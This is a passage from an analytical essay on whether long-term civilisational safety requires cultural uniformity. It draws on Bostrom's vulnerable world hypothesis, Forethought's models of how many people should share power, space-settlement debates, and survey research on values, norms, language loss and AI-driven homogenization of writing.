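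Bostrom's proposed remedy is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level that can prevent threats to itself. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or a moral code that enough people shared and enforced. For example, a singleton could tax minds that only compete and support those that care about art and play. It would probably need to act before the ruthless competitors had most of the resources.

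These scenarios are only possibilities. Play may help people invent things, and conscious thought may be useful or efficient enough to survive. But the scenarios are a serious problem for anyone who expects openness to preserve variety automatically. Hanson worries that cultures now face too little selection, while Bostrom's scenarios illustrate what could be lost under strong selection, since the survivors need only be good at surviving. Someone who wants a permanent variety of lives may therefore need an authority strong enough to protect it, but the same authority could decide to abolish it.

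### Enough safety to be going on with

Other good things depend on safety, but that doesn't make safety infinitely important. Poets need food to write, but that doesn't mean they should spend all their time getting it. Similarly, humanity needs to survive to have music and mountaineering, but it doesn't need to be certain of surviving. A civilisation with a 0.1% risk of extinction per century would have these things for 100,000 years on average. Reducing the risk would give it more time, but people would still have to ask what they were giving up in exchange.

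Hobbes wanted rulers to have enormous power, but even he thought security should aim at more than survival. He wrote that people give up their rights to protect their lives and the means of preserving life so "as not to be weary of it", and that they should give up only as much liberty as they think peace requires. Someone who finds a completely safe life unbearable could therefore argue that it offers more protection than anyone agreed to, although other people might be perfectly happy with it.

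Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb, and he accepts that people have other moral aims. MacAskill and Assadi challenge it because lasting losses can matter a great deal without being existential catastrophes. A permanent uniformity that made the future 5% worse would be one such loss, and maxipok would give no weight to preventing it.

The argument that survivors can change course also has a weakness, because it depends on uniformity being temporary. Suppose a strict world order prevents extinction but makes life 5% less valuable by making everyone alike. If it lasts for 1,000 years out of a million, and people then restore what they lost, the future loses 0.005% of its value. If it lasts the whole million years, the future loses 5%, a thousand times as much. People who accept temporary uniformity for the sake of safety therefore need good evidence that it will end.

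A right to change course may not be enough. An order that watched everyone closely enough to stop a secret weapons programme could also stop a movement for reform. And if its schools had taught one way of life for thirty generations, people might have the right to live differently but be unable to imagine how, or not want to. A government that sincerely wanted to restore variety could make that more likely by letting some communities run their own schools from the beginning, but it would have to accept whatever danger those communities posed.

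## Whether lasting safety requires uniformity

The danger a free community poses depends on what its members can do. An angry man with a rifle can kill dozens of people, but civilisation survives. It might not survive if thousands of people like him could each destroy a city. Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that a future invention could give individuals that power, and that the ordinary variety of human motives would then become deadly.

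### Glass, metal and a battery

Bostrom's main example changes one fact about physics. In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Suppose that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could have begged his colleagues to keep quiet, but other scientists would soon have made the same discovery. Governments could have banned glass, but pieces would have remained for years. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, people abandon the cities, and the authorities execute anyone they catch with the wrong materials.

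Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that can't be put back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless society leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This includes disasters from which humanity could recover.

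In the semi-anarchic condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing highly illegal things, no world body can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom doesn't expect humanity to solve the problem by giving up invention. He thinks a complete halt is unrealistic and would be so harmful that it would itself count as an existential catastrophe. He therefore considers changing what people want and what they can get away with.

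### One person in a million

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He thinks they plausibly make up more than one person in a million, which would mean over 8,000 people today. He argues that changing people's motives would achieve little unless it worked on practically everyone, so making people more alike might not be enough.

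Halving the number of people willing to devastate civilisation may lower the risk only slightly, because we don't know how many attackers it would take. Suppose it could be anything from one to a million, and that each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) is equally likely. If 8,000 people are willing, there is about a 65% chance that they are enough. Halving their number lowers the chance only to 60%, and with just eight people it is still 15%. Bostrom's rough estimate is similar. He thinks halving the group might reduce the risk by 5% or 10%.

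Cultural uniformity would be a poor way to get rid of people who want to commit mass murder. Japan is one of the most culturally uniform rich countries, and in 1995 members of the sect Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Conversely, a world of a thousand cultures would be safe from such attacks if nobody in any of them wanted to commit mass murder, and people would have to be alike only in lacking that motive.

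Future engineers might be able to remove the wish to destroy from every mind and leave people different in other ways. Bostrom mentions the radical re-engineering of human nature only as an extreme possibility, and it isn't clear how precise such changes could be. The wish to destroy may draw on rage, despair or devotion to a cause, and removing all of these to prevent murder would also remove much of value.

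### Watching everyone to stop a few

Bostrom concludes that the only *general* protection would be a combination of extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to computers that scan for suspicious behaviour. If they detect any, an officer watches the recording and can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

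His argument supports policing to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and it supports other powers only if they help with that. A monastery and an anarchist commune could both obey a ban on making deadly pathogens at home without giving up anything they care about. In theory, then, lasting safety requires uniformity only in which acts people avoid.

But to find the few people who are building weapons, the system has to watch everybody. Bostrom admits that people who know they are being recorded might become "blandly conventional", and that an intolerant majority could use the system against anyone with an unusual life. The system also can't allow exceptions, so even the Amish, who avoid much of modern technology, would have to wear cameras around their necks. Bostrom says that if a single attack could kill billions, a country that refused surveillance because its constitution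 protected privacy would be like a failed state that shelters pirates.

How much variety would survive depends largely on what the weapon is made of. If it required artificial DNA, making that DNA could be restricted to a few closely monitored companies, and most people would never notice. Bostrom recommends measures like this, along with background checks in some laboratories, but points out that they protect only against particular inventions. If the weapon could be made from glass, metal and a battery, every home would have to be monitored.

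Society could also wait until such an invention appeared, but there might then be only days to act. Bostrom therefore discusses building the surveillance system in advance and barely using it. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government would only have to switch it on. One safeguard is to require several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the recordings. He adds that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a much worse one built in a panic. It might, but governments could also keep the careful system and add the worse one later.

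Other dangers come from states or large numbers of people rather than lone attackers. Two states might each be able to destroy the other by striking first, and fear could then push them into a war that neither wanted. Bostrom says we would worry less if they felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Those countries are at peace although most Finns and Swedes grow up speaking unrelated languages, so the two states need trust, or an authority that can disarm them both. Similarly, a world body could limit a dangerous pollutant without controlling how people lived in other respects, and it wouldn't matter if a few polluters evaded the limit.

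Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance, because he thinks people already know them. So he gives a reason for surveillance that Toner and others can weigh against their objections, but he doesn't reach a verdict himself.

### How many people should share power

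Differences between people matter in another way when those people are powerholders, meaning they have a real share in deciding how the long-run future goes. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) considers the possibility that advanced AI will leave only a few people with this power, and examines how many powerholders would give the best chance of a near-best future.

The model has four types of powerholder. *Bodhisattvas* (a Buddhist term for those who seek enlightenment for the sake of all beings) have the correct values and want to fill the universe with diverse, flourishing societies. *Rivals* want the same resources for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or untouched space. *Easygoers* want a good life in our own galaxy and care little about what happens beyond it. *Destroyers* will ruin everything if they can.

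Suppose the powerholders hold an auction for the universe. The easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the cheap, distant remainder. Since nearly all the resources are far away, the value of the future is roughly the bodhisattvas' share of them, $B/(B+R)$, where $B$ is the number of bodhisattvas and $R$ the number of rivals. It is zero if there are no bodhisattvas or if there is even one destroyer. If $p$, $q$ and $d$ are the rates of bodhisattvas, rivals and destroyers, the expected value with $N$ powerholders drawn at random is approximately

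$$E(N)=\frac{p}{p+q}\left(1-e^{-(p+q)N}\right)e^{-dN}$$

The first factor is the bodhisattvas' average share when somebody wants the distant galaxies. The second is the chance that somebody does, and the third is the chance that there are no destroyers. The calculation in the table is not Forethought's. It assumes that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, one in 10,000 is a rival and one in 100,000 is a destroyer.

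| Powerholders | Chance of at least one bodhisattva or rival | Chance of no destroyer | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 99.9% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 18% | 99% | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 86% | 90% | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 37% | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly 100% | 0.005% | 0.00002 |

Adding powerholders helps at first, because a small group probably has no bodhisattva in it. Once the group probably has one, each new person mostly adds to the risk of destruction. At these rates, expected value peaks at 0.41, with about 15,000 powerholders.

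Nobody knows the real rates. Forethought guesses how many people have a strong enough commitment to doing good, a sound way of reflecting on their values, and the right initial moral intuitions, and from this estimates that between one person in four and one in a million is a bodhisattva. Its guess for destroyers is between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million. Averaging over that range, Forethought finds that having more powerholders is better, up to about 10,000.

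Forethought also gives reasons for wanting diversity that don't depend on a few exceptionally good people. One is that a dictator surrounded by flatterers may never hear a good objection to his values, while equals who disagree can argue with one another. Most of that benefit comes from having ten to a hundred powerholders instead of one. A larger group, perhaps up to 10,000, is also more likely to include someone who develops a neglected but important moral idea.

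Large groups may also find it easier to fund what *Moral public goods are a big deal* (Forethought, 2026) calls moral public goods, which many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose each powerholder values a unit spent on a private project at 1 and a unit spent on ending factory farming at 0.001, whoever spends it. If everyone contributes one unit, each gives up 1 and gains 0.001 for every contributor. With 100 powerholders, each gains only 0.1, so they won't make the deal, but with 10,000, each gains 10. Forethought thinks this benefit could keep growing up to about a million powerholders, if that many people can make a binding agreement.

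Taken together, the models suggest an ideal of between 10,000 and a million powerholders. Forethought's best guess is that the true figure is higher, because the models leave out fairness and the kind of people who seize power. The models also assume that powerholders differ from one another as much as people picked at random from the world's population. A hundred officials from one government, or a hundred employees of one AI company, would be much less diverse. If each further copy of a good thing adds less value than the last, as the saturation view holds, the case for diversity is probably stronger still.

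The score is debatable, since it gives the easygoers' happy galaxy practically no value and is useless to anyone who doubts that there are correct values. But the model helps explain when diversity is dangerous. The expected value falls at high numbers only because a single destroyer can ruin everything, which Forethought thinks is rather unlikely. If society could prevent that one act, the last factor in the formula would disappear, and the expected value would rise to 0.5 and stay there however many people shared power. Policing a few acts well could therefore make it safe for powerholders to be numerous and diverse.

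### Two ways to lose ten towns

Uniformity has its own risks, because similar things tend to fail together. In the 1840s, many poor families in Ireland lived on a single variety of potato, the Lumper. When a new blight arrived, the plants had almost no resistance to it, and about a million people died in the famine that followed.

In 1999, the ecologists Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau expressed this idea mathematically and called it the insurance hypothesis. If species respond differently to changes in the weather, some do well in years when others do badly, so the ecosystem's total output varies less. Its average output can also rise, because species that suit the current weather take over from those that don't.

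Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist Robert May applied ecological ideas to banks in 2011. A bank can reduce its own risk by spreading its money over many kinds of investment. But if every bank does this in the same way, they all end up with the same investments, and one bad year can make them all fail together. The same could be true of cultures. If every city in the world had the same mixture of a hundred cultures, the cities would all be alike despite the variety within each, and a plan or ideology that ruined one might ruin the rest.

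This argument is compatible with Bostrom's because the two are about different kinds of failure. Suppose ten towns each have a 10% chance of going badly wrong. If they are exactly alike, either all go wrong or none do, but if they are different enough, they go wrong independently.

| What happens when one town goes wrong | Chance of losing all ten if they are alike | Chance of losing all ten if they are independent |
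|---|---|---|
| It ruins only itself | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| It ruins all ten | 10% | 65% |

Variety protects well against failures that stay local, such as a failed crop or a foolish marriage law, because one surviving town is enough to start again. But it increases the danger when any one failure would destroy everyone, as with an engineered plague that spreads everywhere, because it creates more ways for such a disaster to happen.

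The figures exaggerate the contrast, since no two towns are perfectly alike or perfectly independent. Variety among towns also can't help against a threat such as a large asteroid, which would hit them all. Still, the example suggests that a society should aim for common standards in plague laboratories and variety in nearly everything else.

Bostrom calls a world government a possible single point of failure, because if it went wrong it could ruin everyone. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, he says, it might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live. Several governments that cooperated only on weapons inspections would reduce this risk. But they might take decades to reach an agreement, and Bostrom cites the slow progress of nuclear disarmament as a reason not to count on them.

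### Neighbours with different rules

Philosophers have long tried to design a society with few common rules and many ways of life. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick doubted that one kind of life could be best for people as different as the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, the actress Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra. He proposed that utopia should be a framework in which people can start any community that others will join voluntarily, and leave any community they dislike. A community can be as strict as its members want, as long as it doesn't force its ideals on outsiders.

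A right to leave does little for children who don't know that other communities exist. Scott Alexander addresses this problem in a 2014 essay that imagines an archipelago with enough islands for every group to have its own. A central government stops the islands from attacking one another and handles problems that spread between them, such as pollution. It also makes sure that children learn about the other islands and can leave when they grow up. This government has more duties than Nozick's framework requires, but it protects people who were born into a community without agreeing to join it.

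Nozick's and Alexander's proposals both depend on most of an island's mistakes affecting only that island. In a vulnerable world, some mistakes would harm other islands too. Biologists on a peaceful island could cause the death of everyone in the archipelago if they failed to secure their pathogens. The central government would therefore need the power to inspect every island, including those founded by people who wanted to avoid inspection. It could still leave their religion, food and marriages alone, and it would have little reason to visit an island with no laboratories unless dangerous work was very easy to hide.

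Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* gives a reason to keep the inspectors' powers narrow. The essay is mainly about how people should treat AI systems with values unlike their own. "Clippy" is the standard example of an alien mind, a machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Carlsmith argues that even with different goals, we could behave as badly as Clippy if we remade the world to suit ourselves. He thinks human ethics contains something better, which he calls "liberalism/niceness/boundaries". It includes giving some weight to what others want, and leaving them alone in their own space unless they are harming someone.

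To test the idea, Carlsmith imagines kind, law-abiding humans who love paperclips and fill their garages with boxes of them. Their neighbours may think this is a sad waste, but that gives nobody a right to stop them. He argues that the more kinds of difference a society accepts as grounds for force, the more it invites violence or requires everyone to have the same values. He doesn't think privacy protects everything, since people may not torture their children or conscious computer programs, even at home.

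Carlsmith then supposes that the paperclip lovers are unusually productive and have large families. Without breaking a law or cheating anyone, they come to own nearly all the resources of the future and turn most of the galaxies into paperclips. Everyone else still has plenty of space. He considers this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is quite different from murder or invasion and doesn't justify the same response.

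For someone who values variety, this is a serious weakness. The boundaries keep every way of life in existence, but one can still dominate, as in Stirling's example of a hundred people of whom 91 speak the same language. A tax on the largest group could help the others grow, but Carlsmith only asks when such taxes would be fair. He concludes that good boundaries can't guarantee a good future by themselves, and that people who care about love, joy and beauty also need enough power to keep these things going.

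### Worlds too far away to police

Some writers hope that humanity can become more varied by spreading into space. The planetary scientist Ian Crawford favours a federal world government that would deal only with problems smaller governments can't solve. Crawford (2019), in *Widening Perspectives*, still expects cultural diversity on Earth to go on declining, and thinks settling other planets could reverse the loss. He cites Mill's "different experiments of living" and the philosopher Olaf Stapledon, who imagined a community of worlds, each with its own kind of humanity, pooling what they had learned.

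Crawford (2014) wants a civilisation that is at peace but still exciting to live in. He argues in *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* that even a society that filled the Solar System would eventually run out of new things to discover, so only starships can prevent stagnation permanently. He bases this on John Locke's view that all our ideas ultimately come from experience, and concludes that people have to discover new things because they can't imagine them. This seems too pessimistic, since composers have written an enormous variety of music for the same few instruments, and mathematicians can prove new theorems without leaving Earth. The argument that distant settlers would develop different cultures is much stronger, because they would have different surroundings and little contact with home.

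The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks large-scale expansion into space would be far too dangerous. *Brightening the skies* (Crawford, 2022) summarises his argument in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion could lead to totalitarian government and to wars between planets that destroy civilisation. The philosopher Émile Torres similarly argued in 2018 that settlers would develop into different species with different cultures and technologies as they spread out, and would have reason to fear one another. On this view, no central government could keep the peace, because its messages and police would take too long to arrive.

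Wars in space could be extraordinarily destructive. *The lethality of interplanetary warfare* (Crawford and Baxter, 2015) emphasises how much energy a civilisation that travels between planets would control. A civilisation that can send people to another star can also send weapons there. A one-tonne object moving at a tenth of the speed of light has as much energy as about 108 megatons of TNT, roughly twice the yield of the largest bomb ever tested.

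Individual settlements might not be free or varied either. *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* (2010) argues that the harshness and isolation of space would encourage tyranny. People on Mars couldn't easily leave a bad government, because whoever controlled the air supply would control them, and a revolution that damaged the machinery could kill everyone. Space might then contain many very different societies, each allowing little difference among its members. That would satisfy someone who values variety between cultures, but it wouldn't help dissenters within those societies.

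In *Interplanetary federalism* (2015), Crawford argues for more federalism, because only a federation could protect cultural differences between the settlements, reduce the risk of war and defend individual rights at the same time. His proposal resembles Alexander's archipelago, with planets in place of islands. A federation could work within the Solar System, where a message from Earth reaches Mars in less than half an hour. But a government ten light-years away would need ten years to hear about a secret weapon and at least another ten to respond. Crawford recognises that political union may be hopeless at such distances.

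Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, concludes that a civilisation would do better to stay together. He describes machinery that could keep the Earth habitable for 9.1 quadrillion years, including a giant shade to block the ageing Sun and an artificial replacement for it, powered by fusion in the atmospheres of the giant planets. Scattered settlements would protect against a disaster in one star system, but Harry thinks they would drift apart in ideology and technology, and that one might return after millions of years to conquer its old home. He considers fragmentation the greater risk because astronomical disasters are predictable and civilisations aren't.

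This comparison leaves out the danger that a civilisation will destroy itself at home. Ord attributes most of the risk in the coming century to new technology, and astronomers can't predict an engineered plague. Harry accepts that his plan works only if the yearly risk of self-destruction is close to zero, but a united civilisation would have no survivors elsewhere if it did destroy itself. It would also depend completely on its machines. Harry says a failure of the sunshade would wipe out life on Earth within hours, though he would keep spares ready. He suggests that relying on one system might make people more cooperative, but it would also give a saboteur a single target.

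Whether settlements around other stars make humanity safer depends on what can travel between them. A plague on Earth wouldn't spread by itself to people twenty light-years away, and a dictator on Earth would find it hard to rule them. Distance protects settlements from dangers like these, but each new settlement is also a possible attacker. Spreading out makes extinction less likely if defenders can usually stop a weapon from another star, but may make it more likely if they can't. Nobody yet knows whether they can.

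The easiest time to impose rules on settlers would be before they left. Forethought suggests that other powerholders could refuse to let a potential destroyer leave the Solar System without a verifiable commitment. Verifying even one traveller's intentions is hard. A commitment that also bound the traveller's descendants for ten thousand years would come close to locking in their values. It would leave them less free to diverge, though divergence was Crawford's reason for sending settlers.

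## Whether safer societies become more alike

Even if lasting safety doesn't require uniformity, a society might drift into it once it is safe. Life can also become more varied within each society while societies become more like one another. Surveys suggest that people in secure countries are more willing to let others live as they like. But nearly half of the world's 7,000 languages are in danger of disappearing, many of them in countries at peace.

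### Two towns

Imagine two large towns of equal size. Everyone in one speaks Basque, and everyone in the other speaks Finnish, an unrelated language. Then half of each town moves to the other. Over the next few generations, most Basque-speaking families switch to Finnish, until 90% of people in each town speak it. The table gives the chance that two people picked at random speak different languages.

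| | Both from the same town | One from each town | Both from the combined population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| After the move | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After most families switch | 18% | 18% | 18% |

The move changes where people find variety without reducing the total. By the last stage, the two towns together have lost nearly two-thirds of their variety, yet each is still more varied than it was at the start. A woman whose grandmother never met a foreigner might reasonably think the world was becoming more diverse, while a linguist comparing the two towns would think the opposite.

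Mixing also affects which ways of life are possible. If everyone in a town keeps the Sabbath, the shops close, the streets are quiet and children have friends to play with after prayers. A family that keeps it alone in a mixed town can't have most of that. But someone who wants to give up the Sabbath will find it much easier in the mixed town. People who value variety may therefore disagree about whether mixing was a loss, even though the total variety is the same.

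### What people want when they feel secure

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued in *Cultural Evolution* (2018) that security makes people accept a wider range of ways to live. He wrote that people who are unsure of surviving tend to unite behind a strong leader, obey the group's norms and reject outsiders, while people who grow up taking survival for granted care more about choosing how to live. *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* quotes his colleague Christian Welzel, who says people who grow up secure come to prefer "diversity over uniformity".

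Inglehart calls this condition "existential security", but unlike Ord he means people's confidence in their own survival. The generation he mainly had in mind grew up after the Second World War with plenty of food and a welfare state, but also under the threat of thousands of nuclear weapons.

Inglehart and Welzel (2010), in *Changing Mass Priorities*, used almost 400 surveys from around the world to measure what they call self-expression values, which include trust, tolerance, support for gender equality and an emphasis on free speech. Across 86 societies, these values had a correlation of 0.81 with income per head, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Their average correlation with ten measures of development was 0.77. Among high-income countries alone, that average fell to 0.57, and the correlation with income fell to 0.43.

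These relationships are strong, but none of the ten measures, which include internet use and the share of people who work in services, measures danger directly. Tolerance is also not the same as variety, since people could approve of unusual lives and still lead ordinary ones. They might even enforce tolerance on one another. Inglehart describes how attitudes to homosexuality changed slowly in rich countries until the new norms seemed dominant, and pressure to conform then began to favour them. Swedes and Norwegians, for example, now largely agree about divorce and abortion. Swedes may have more choice in how to live than their grandmothers had, while disagreeing less about how people should be allowed to live.

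*A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* (Young, Ackland and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring variety itself. The researchers used a computer program to sort the people in each of 114 national samples, from 57 countries, into two camps based on their answers to 14 questions about matters such as abortion, incomes and democracy. A country's score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, had practically no relationship with the spread of opinion inside the camps, but it accounted for about 41% of the differences in how evenly people were split between them. Less developed countries usually had a large, culturally conservative majority and a small liberal minority, while the camps in more developed countries were closer in size.

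When a country moves from a 90–10 split to an even one, the chance that two people belong to different camps rises from 18% to 50%, by the same arithmetic as for the two towns. This increase in variety may not last. In the most developed countries, the liberal camp is already usually the larger one, and if it grew to 90%, the chance would fall back to 18%. The variety would then have been a stage between one majority and another. Nobody has followed enough countries for long enough to know whether this will happen.

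Even in the United States, which researchers have studied closely, the trend depends on the measure. Young and colleagues find that the two American camps moved further apart between 2008 and 2020. In *Endogenous Partitions*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023) also group people by their values, but they find that US polarisation has been stable.

### Threats and strict rules

The psychologist Michele Gelfand calls a culture tight if it has many strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, and loose if its norms are weak and people tolerate deviance. For *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (2011), she and her colleagues surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations. They asked how far people agreed with statements such as "People in this country almost always comply with social norms", and whether each of 12 behaviours, such as flirting, eating or swearing, was appropriate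 in 15 settings, from a funeral to a public park.

Gelfand and colleagues found tighter norms in nations that had faced more danger, after allowing for national income. The correlation was 0.47 for natural disasters, 0.41 for territorial threats from neighbours between 1918 and 2001, and 0.36 for the past prevalence of infectious disease. They suggest that people under threat need strict norms to coordinate, for example to share scarce food or defend a border. The highest correlation, 0.77, was with population density in the year 1500, but its significance level suggests it rests on only about a dozen nations, and a safe society could still be crowded.

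Many countries don't fit this pattern. A correlation of 0.41 means that territorial threats account for only about a sixth of the differences in tightness that income leaves unexplained. Tightness scores ranged from 1.6 in Ukraine to 12.3 in Pakistan. Norway, one of the safest countries, scored 9.5, making it tighter than China at 7.9. Brazil and Venezuela, which have had some of the world's highest murder rates, scored 3.5 and 3.7.

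Safety may affect how strict a country's norms are, but strict norms may also make a country safer, since tight nations had less burglary and murder. The researchers also questioned only about 200 people in each nation, half of them students, mostly in one or two cities.

It is also unclear how closely strict norms are related to sameness. Uz (2015), in *The Index of Cultural Tightness and Looseness Among 68 Countries*, assumes a close connection, treating tightness as similarity in people's values, norms and behaviour. Gelfand and colleagues asked about rules, and people can follow the same rules, such as keeping quiet on the train, while practising different religions and living quite differently.

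More recently, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms and compared the answers with data from twenty years earlier. The comparison suggests that norms have generally become more permissive in much of the world, but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) reports that norms differ more from one situation to another than from one culture to another. For example, people all over the world think it is fine to wear headphones in the street and wrong to wear them at a funeral.

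### Patents and the population of Uganda

Security may loosen norms, and Jackson, Gelfand and colleagues (2019) tried to find out what happens next. In *The loosening of American culture over 200 years*, they compared how often American books published between 1800 and 2000 used 20 words that suggest strict norms, such as "restrain", and 20 that suggest loose ones, such as "freedom". The strict words became rarer and the loose ones more common.

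They then compared this index with four yearly measures of creativity and four of social order. In looser years, Americans applied for more patents and trademarks, made more films and gave their babies less conventional names. They also had more household debt, more teenage pregnancies and lower high school enrollment. Crime didn't fit the pattern because it was lower in looser years. If the other results are right, a society that loosens its norms becomes more inventive but somewhat less orderly.

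But any two things that rise or fall steadily over many years will seem related. Koplenig and Wolfer (2022), in *Both the validity of the cultural tightness index…*, repeated the analysis with series that had nothing to do with American norms. The index of strict norms had a correlation of −0.68 with patents, but life expectancy in Costa Rica had a stronger one (−0.77), as did the population of Uganda (0.70). When Koplenig and Wolfer used models that account for each year's figure depending on earlier ones, the index didn't predict any of the eight measures. Their criticism means that these two centuries of data give no good reason to believe in the trade-off, though they don't deny that American culture loosened or that looser norms might encourage invention.

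### Values that spread apart and languages that vanish

In the World Values Survey, countries' values mostly grew further apart between 1981 and 2022. Differences among 76 countries widened on 27 of 40 questions, most of all on those about tolerance and obedience. The spread in countries' answers on whether homosexuality is justifiable more than doubled. Rich Western countries moved furthest from the rest, while geography became a better predictor of which countries held similar values.

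On some questions, countries have moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18%, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%. Countries changing in the same way at different speeds could grow apart for a while before converging, but they wouldn't move in opposite directions. These opposite shifts count against the idea that one culture is taking over the world, though Hanson, who fears something like that, is mainly worried about elites.

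Languages are much better evidence of narrowing. In *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (2022), Lindell Bromham and colleagues compared 6,511 languages on 51 possible causes of decline. Languages were more endangered where there were more roads, which make it easier for people to move away or for outsiders to arrive, and where people spent more years at school. Contact with other languages did not by itself put a language at risk. The researchers estimate that without intervention the rate of loss could triple within 40 years, with at least one language disappearing every month.

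A language can survive the arrival of roads and schools. Some schools in Wales once punished children for speaking Welsh, and many now teach in it. Survival depends on whether people can use their own language at school and at work. A safe society could make that possible, but it would have to do so deliberately, because parents who want their children to get good jobs have a strong reason to choose the more widely spoken language.

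Danger destroys languages too. The 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora wiped out the Tambora language by killing its speakers. The Irish famine killed or drove abroad a great many Irish speakers. Epidemics and conquest destroyed languages across the Americas on a far larger scale. A safer world would prevent losses like these, but it might still lose languages if parents freely chose to raise their children in other ones.

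### Pizza and Christmas

Shared AI tools could make people more alike in what they write and invent. In a 2025 meta-analysis of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, Niklas Holzner, Sebastian Maier and Stefan Feuerriegel found that people who worked with AI produced slightly more creative work than people who worked alone (by 0.27 standard deviations), but their ideas as a group were much less varied (by 0.86). If the results follow a bell curve, a typical set of AI-assisted ideas was less varied than about 80% of the unaided sets.

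AI suggestions may also make ideas converge on one culture's habits. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people from India and the United States to write short texts about their own cultures, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. When they started writing about their favourite food or holiday, the tool tended to suggest pizza or Christmas.

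Part of the cause may be the training that makes AI models helpful and harmless. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) cites several studies in which this training reduced the range of concepts and language in a model's output. In the paper's own experiment, an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote love stories about a nurse, who was usually a woman in a relationship with a man. Even when a story began with a nurse and "his partner", the model sometimes changed the plot to make the nurse female. This is a small example of a safety measure accidentally causing uniformity.

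These experiments measure short pieces of work rather than how people live, and mostly involve people who all use the same tool. Someone who spends an hour brainstorming with a chatbot might still practise an unusual religion and raise her children in a rare language. AI translation might even help her pass on the language, since her children could deal with the rest of the world without giving it up. The effect on culture will depend partly on whether a billion people go on using a handful of similar models.

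### Safety, or the things that come with it

Countries that became safer in the twentieth century usually also became richer, better educated and better connected, so the effects of these changes are hard to separate. Gelfand and colleagues' results help because they control for income. Wars and terrorist attacks are also useful to study, since they can make people feel much less safe before incomes or schools have had time to change. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* describes two such cases. During the 2006 war between Israel and Lebanon, young Israelis attached more importance to security, tradition and power, and less to independence and new experiences. Finnish teenagers cared more about security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but their concern soon returned to normal.

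This is the best evidence that danger itself makes people more conservative, and that wealth isn't the whole explanation. But the Finnish case suggests that the effect of a brief shock doesn't last long. Growing up in danger may matter more, as Inglehart thinks, but its effect is much harder to separate from other causes.

Wealth doesn't have the same effect everywhere either. Canada and Hong Kong both had incomes of about $25,000 per head in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Religion, history and politics evidently affect how people's values change as they get richer.

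So far, safety seems more likely to widen the range of lives that people accept, while most of the measured narrowing comes from roads, schooling and shared media. A society could in principle become safe without becoming uniform, for example by curing its diseases while still teaching in fifty languages. In practice, people have usually needed schools, trade and good communications to become safe.

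### From Norway to a far safer future

Through most of history, nearly half of all children died before they grew up. In Norway and Japan today, fewer than one in 200 dies before the age of five. If people's values depend on whether they can take survival for granted, safety may already have had most of its effect in such countries, and removing the last few dangers might change little. The weaker correlations among rich countries fit this idea, though correlations also tend to shrink among places that are already similar.

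None of these countries has been free of the risk of nuclear war or engineered plagues. So the surveys cover people who feel personally safe in a dangerous world and can't show how people would live if humanity had existential security. No society has yet had the very long lives or AI-run institutions that could make uniformity permanent.

The surveys also cover a very short time. A family can give up its language in three generations, but a new language usually takes many centuries to develop. A survey covering forty years will therefore record many languages dying and hardly any appearing, even if losses and gains would balance over ten thousand years. They might not balance if people everywhere stay in touch.

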